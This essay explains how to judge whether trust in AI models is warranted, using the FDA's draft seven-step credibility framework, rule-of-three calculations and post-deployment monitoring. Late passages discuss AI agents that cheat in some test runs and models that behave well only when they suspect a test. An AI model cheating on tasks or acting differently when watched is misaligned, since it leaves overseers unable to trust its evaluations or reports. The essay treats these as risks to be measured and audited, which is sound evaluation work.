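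The formal definition is looser than this example. It requires only that some possible change to the model's ability would change the person's trust, and replacing the program with a coin flip would do that. It is more useful to ask which faults would lower the clinic's trust, and to call the trust warranted with respect to those faults.

### Trust from reasons and trust from behaviour

Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic if it comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its outputs, and that process has to match the user's idea of good reasoning. A patient may be able to follow every branch of a small decision tree without knowing which blood values ought to matter. That patient can't gain intrinsic trust in the tree, but a specialist can.

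Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, just as people trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It is trust in the evaluation, because the user has to believe that the evaluation cases resemble future ones and that only a model able to keep the contract would have passed.

| Evidence | Kind of trust | When it supports the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | Intrinsic | The reader knows what good reasons look like |
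| An explanation or written reasoning | Intrinsic | It is also faithful |
| A held-out test | Extrinsic | Future cases come from the same distribution |
| A stress test | Extrinsic | The inputs check the contract in question |
| A record in use | Extrinsic | Conditions stay the same, and someone learns the right answers |
| An expert's opinion | Extrinsic | The expert is competent and has seen enough |

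Evidence about a program's reasoning can influence the trust of people who couldn't judge that evidence themselves. For example, a radiologist may inspect a program's reasoning without ever relying on the program, and a patient may then trust the program because the radiologist approved it. The patient's trust is extrinsic because it rests on the radiologist's approval, even though the radiologist examined the reasoning.

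Stress tests also cross the line, because they use behaviour alone to find out something about a model's reasons.

A test set and a record of the system in use are both worth having because they have opposite weaknesses. Engineers can design a test set around one contract, but its cases may not resemble real ones. The cases the system meets in use are real, but nobody chooses them, so a contract may go unchecked for years.

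### The FDA's seven steps

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for drug developers, proposes a way to match evidence to risk. It covers models whose outputs support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes models used to discover drugs, and the FDA refers device makers to separate guidance.

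The draft defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, established by collecting evidence. The company, called the sponsor, goes through seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other evidence they will consider.
3. Assess the model risk.
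4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA illustrates the early steps with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In past trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to send low-risk participants home, so the question is which participants those are. In the context of use, a model sorts participants into high and low risk from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and only its output affects the decision.

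Model risk combines influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, with consequence, which is how bad the result of a wrong decision would be. It depends on how the model is used, so the same program can be high-risk in one role and low-risk in another. For Drug A, influence is high because the model's output alone determines who goes home. Consequence is also high because a participant could have the reaction where nobody can treat it. Because the model risk is therefore high, the FDA would expect stricter performance criteria and more detailed documents than for a low-risk model.

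In a second example, cameras and a model check whether every vial of Drug B contains the right volume. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates influence as low and model risk as medium.

This rating is fair for a fault that affects a whole batch, but too generous for isolated faults. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 20 contains no underfilled vials 98% of the time. The model is then almost the only check on that vial, so its influence is high. A second source of evidence lowers the model's influence only for the mistakes that source can catch.

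### From model risk to an amount of evidence

The FDA gives no formula for how much evidence a given risk requires, but the rule of three provides a rough one. Let $B$ be the benefit of sending one low-risk participant home and $L$ the harm if that participant has the reaction there. Let $c$ be the share of such reactions that another safeguard catches in time to prevent the harm. If $p$ is the rate of reactions among people the model calls low-risk, sending them home does more good than harm when

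$$p\,(1-c)\,L<B$$

To show this with 95% confidence, the sponsor needs records of about

$$n=\frac{3\,(1-c)\,L}{B}$$

people whom the model called low-risk, none of whom had the reaction. Here $L$ stands for consequence and $1-c$ for influence. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit and there is no other safeguard, the sponsor needs about 3,000 people. If a nurse telephones each participant every few hours and this prevents the harm in 90% of reactions, about 300 are enough.

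The Drug A example stops at step 3 because the right checks depend on details that a hypothetical case doesn't have. The rest of the example is therefore invented, but the requirements are the FDA's.

In step 4, the sponsor describes the model, its data and its training, and plans a test on independent data. The FDA suggests using data from a different clinical trial or health system. The sponsor of Drug A chooses a completed trial that wasn't used in training. Its participants all stayed overnight, so staff could record any reaction. If a doctor were reviewing the model's predictions, the FDA would want the test to measure how the doctor and model perform together.

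In steps 5 and 6, the sponsor runs the test and reports the results, including that the analysts had to depart from the plan by leaving out participants with a missing blood test. None of the 400 people the model classified as low-risk had the reaction, which puts the upper bound on the reaction rate at 0.75%. That is far above the 0.1% the sponsor could accept without another safeguard.

At step 7, the FDA says the sponsor can bring in other evidence so that the model has less influence, do more rigorous tests or add data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. The sponsor of Drug A adds the telephone calls. If the calls prevent 90% of the harm, as hoped, the acceptable rate rises to 1% and the 400 records are enough, but the sponsor now needs evidence for the 90% figure.

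### Whether the guidance is still a draft

The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as one, as does *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), a guide by the technology vendor IntuitionLabs last updated on 22 October. Even if the guidance were finalized, companies could depart from its recommendations if they met the legal requirements in another way.

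In January 2026, the FDA published ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, which it wrote with the European Medicines Agency. It is uncertain when the final guidance will appear. In July, the journalist Kelly Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency's work on AI.

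### Right reasons or fit performance

The ideas in the first three steps come from ASME V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The society developed it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stresses in an artificial heart valve, which use equations that engineers wrote and understand. Engineers still have to check that the software solves the equations correctly and that the equations fit the real valve, but they know a good deal about why the model produces its results before they measure its performance.

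The FDA could borrow the standard's way of deciding how much evidence is enough, but its plan for an AI model can't rely on knowing why the model produces its outputs, because nobody wrote down the rule that a trained network follows.

Most of the FDA framework's requirements concern data and performance. The FDA acknowledges that it may be hard to understand how AI models reach their conclusions. It responds by asking for openness about how the developer built the model, but doesn't require an explanation of the outputs. The sponsor lists the model's inputs and justifies the choice of method, so a reviewer could spot an obvious shortcut, such as the name of the hospital among the inputs. The FDA also warns in a footnote that a model can learn features peculiar to one group of patients that have little to do with anatomy or disease. But the sponsor doesn't have to show that the outputs depend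 on the right features. The framework therefore requires fit performance, much as London does, and treats the reasons for an output as information that may help a reviewer find a problem.

Good performance figures could mislead in the case of Drug A. Everyone in the earlier trials was under observation for 24 hours. Suppose nurses noticed early signs in some participants and treated them, stopping the reaction before it became serious. If the records list these people as having had no serious reaction, the model may learn that people like them are at low risk and send them home, where nobody will notice the early signs. The asthma patients in Caruana and colleagues' study looked safe for the same reason.

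A test on another completed trial would not reveal the mistake, because everyone in that trial stayed overnight too. More data of the same kind would only make the sponsor more confident. The FDA asks sponsors to explain how the test data apply to the context of use, and a careful reviewer could raise the problem there. But the reviewer would need to know what nurses do on the ward, which isn't in the model or its score.

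### Systems without a fixed context of use

Drug A's model is used to answer one question, whereas the same general-purpose language model may be used to draft a letter and to explain a blood test. Its user often decides on the context of use moments before relying on the answer, so nobody could complete step 2 for every use. Trusting such a model also has no single meaning. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusted even a word processor for some tasks and not others. He expected it to handle simple documents well and crash on long ones, and he became wary again after every update.

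The FDA has begun to consider this problem for medical devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for comments and sets no policy. According to the health technology publication Digital Health Insights, the paper warns that methods for testing software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit these devices.

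The law firm Katten describes the paper's two measures of risk as a device's clinical significance and its autonomy, which resemble consequence and influence. The FDA suggests evaluating devices before release with a "competency assessment" loosely inspired by the training of doctors. A device would first be tested on benchmarks outside the clinic, and a clinical evaluation would then confirm that it works as intended.

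The same exam result is weaker evidence about an AI model than about a doctor, although neither is tested on every possible patient. We can learn a lot about doctors from exams partly because doctors are human. A student who interprets fifty unfamiliar X-rays correctly has almost certainly looked at them, but GPT-5 could answer most of one medical journal's picture questions without the pictures. Examiners also know roughly which mistakes a tired or careless student makes, but they have much less experience of how models fail. The clinical part of the assessment therefore matters more for a model than for a doctor with the same score.

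Many of these devices will run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company may train and update. Katten notes that monitoring after release may have to cover the foundation model as well as the device maker's own model. Without that monitoring, a hospital could unknowingly use a different model from the one it tested.

A hospital can avoid part of the difficulty by limiting how staff use the assistant. If they may use it only to summarise discharge letters, and a doctor signs every summary, the hospital can define that context of use and test the assistant in it. The evidence then supports only that use, not the others that staff will be tempted to try.

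### Two equally capable models

General capability scores don't replace such tests, as two of the strongest public models of late 2026 illustrate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

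The company tests both agents in 25 invented scenarios. The first agent cheats in 1% of runs and the second in 4%. Someone who knew only their capability scores could not have predicted which would cheat more.

Even so, a buyer needs the results for each scenario as well as the averages. If every scenario had the same number of runs, the second agent could have reached 4% by always cheating in one scenario and never in the other 24. An agent that cheated occasionally in all 25 could have the same rate. The buyer could work around the first pattern by keeping the agent away from one kind of task, but that would not work for the second.

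Small rates also add up over many tasks. Suppose the company gives each agent 100 tasks like those in the test, and cheating is equally likely on all of them. The chance of at least one case of cheating is 63% for the first agent and 98% for the second. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the test does, which would make both figures too high.

Whether the difference matters depends on the model risk. Either model may do if an engineer reviews each piece of code and reliably notices cheating, but even a 1% cheating rate may be too high for an agent that works overnight with access to customers' accounts. The cheating rate covers only one contract, so a company that handles medical records needs separate evidence on whether the agent keeps them private.

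A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use if it classifies the situation as a likely test and might behave differently otherwise.

### What each view would require before deployment

The three views of credibility could all use the FDA's steps, but they would fill in the plan differently.

| View | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
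| Credibility needs its own tests | Written contracts, a stress test for each, and a comparison of retrained copies | Repeat the stress tests for every new version, and add contracts as people discover new shortcuts |
| Well-measured accuracy is enough | Validation across the places of use, then a trial that measures outcomes | Audit the outcomes, and withdraw the model if they get worse |
| The reasons must be right | Evidence of what the outputs depend on, which an expert has judged | Check the reasons again after each update, and watch for changes in the cues the model uses |

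For Drug A, someone who wants to test the model's credibility separately from its accuracy would train several copies with different random seeds. If copies with equal scores disagree about whether some participants are at low risk, the data are not enough to determine those participants' risk, and the sponsor could keep them in hospital. The sponsor could also stress-test the model, for example by changing the recorded hour of a blood test to check that hospital routine doesn't affect the prediction. Stress tests can reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for.

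Someone who relies on measured accuracy would want a new trial in which the model classifies participants by risk but everyone still stays overnight. The sponsor learns how many "low-risk" participants have the reaction, and the ward treats those who do. This trial is safe because nobody acts on the model, but that also means it can't show what happens to people without the ward's care. To compare the outcomes of staying and going home, the sponsor then needs a further trial that sends some people home.

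A person who insists on right reasons would ask which laboratory values most affect the model's verdicts, and whether those values plausibly affect how the body handles Drug A. A specialist could then notice that the "low-risk" group includes people whom nurses had treated early. This is the most direct way to find the mistake that past trials share, provided that the explanation accurately reflects how the model reaches its verdicts. Because there are only a handful of laboratory values, the sponsor could avoid most of the doubt about the explanation by using a model that a specialist can read directly.

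Running a few stress tests on an existing data set may take days, while a trial with 3,000 low-risk participants would take far longer and cost far more. For a low-risk use, such as suggesting a filing category that a clerk can correct, a local test of accuracy is enough. For Drug A, the stress tests and the specialist's review should come first, because either could end the project before anyone pays for a trial or any patient goes home without monitoring.

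### What each view would require after deployment

Monitoring outcomes is the most direct check on a deployed model, but it can be slow, and it reveals errors only after they have caused harm. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A sends 20 people home each week and 0.5% of them have the reaction, five times the rate the sponsor accepted without a safeguard. On average, the first reaction comes after 200 people, or ten weeks.

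Monitoring the inputs gives faster warning. If a laboratory changes its equipment and the average potassium reading rises, the sponsor can notice within days, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. But many changes in the inputs are harmless, and some dangerous changes don't appear in them. If participants begin to take another medicine that isn't among the model's inputs, their laboratory values may look the same while their risk rises. Knowing which values the model relies on helps the sponsor decide which changes to investigate.

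Using a model can also remove the data needed to check it. Participants at home may not report mild reactions, so the model's record could look better after deployment than before. The sponsor could keep a random tenth of the low-risk group in hospital, which would give complete records for an unbiased sample at a tenth of the cost of keeping the whole group.

Random checks work for AI agents too. If an agent cheats in 4% of runs, a company that reviews 74 randomly chosen runs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, as long as the reviewer can recognise cheating. If the agent cheats in 1% of runs, the company needs to review 299 for the same chance. A company therefore has to review more runs of a more trustworthy agent to confirm from its own experience how often the agent cheats.

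The FDA asks for plans to monitor a deployed model mainly in drug manufacturing, where a model may stay in use for years. The manufacturer decides in advance which performance measures to watch, how often to check them and what result will trigger a new test. If the model or the factory changes, the manufacturer assesses the effect and may have to repeat parts of the credibility plan, including training and testing. It tells the FDA about changes that affect performance, as the regulations require. The amount of monitoring, like the amount of evidence needed before deployment, depends on the model risk.

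The views differ most on what should trigger a new assessment. Suppose a clinic uses a program that relies on ink marks when it assesses photographs of skin lesions, and the nurses start marking every lesion. Someone who monitors accuracy would learn of the problem only after the program had sent patients for unnecessary biopsies. Someone who had written a contract about ink would repeat the stress test when the nurses changed their routine. A clinic that already knew the program relied on ink could have told the nurses not to mark lesions before photographing them.

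The clinic's knowledge of which cue is used goes out of date when the vendor retrains the program, since the new version may use a different cue and still have the same score. Photographing ten harmless moles with and without ink takes no more than an afternoon, so the clinic can repeat at least that test for every new version.
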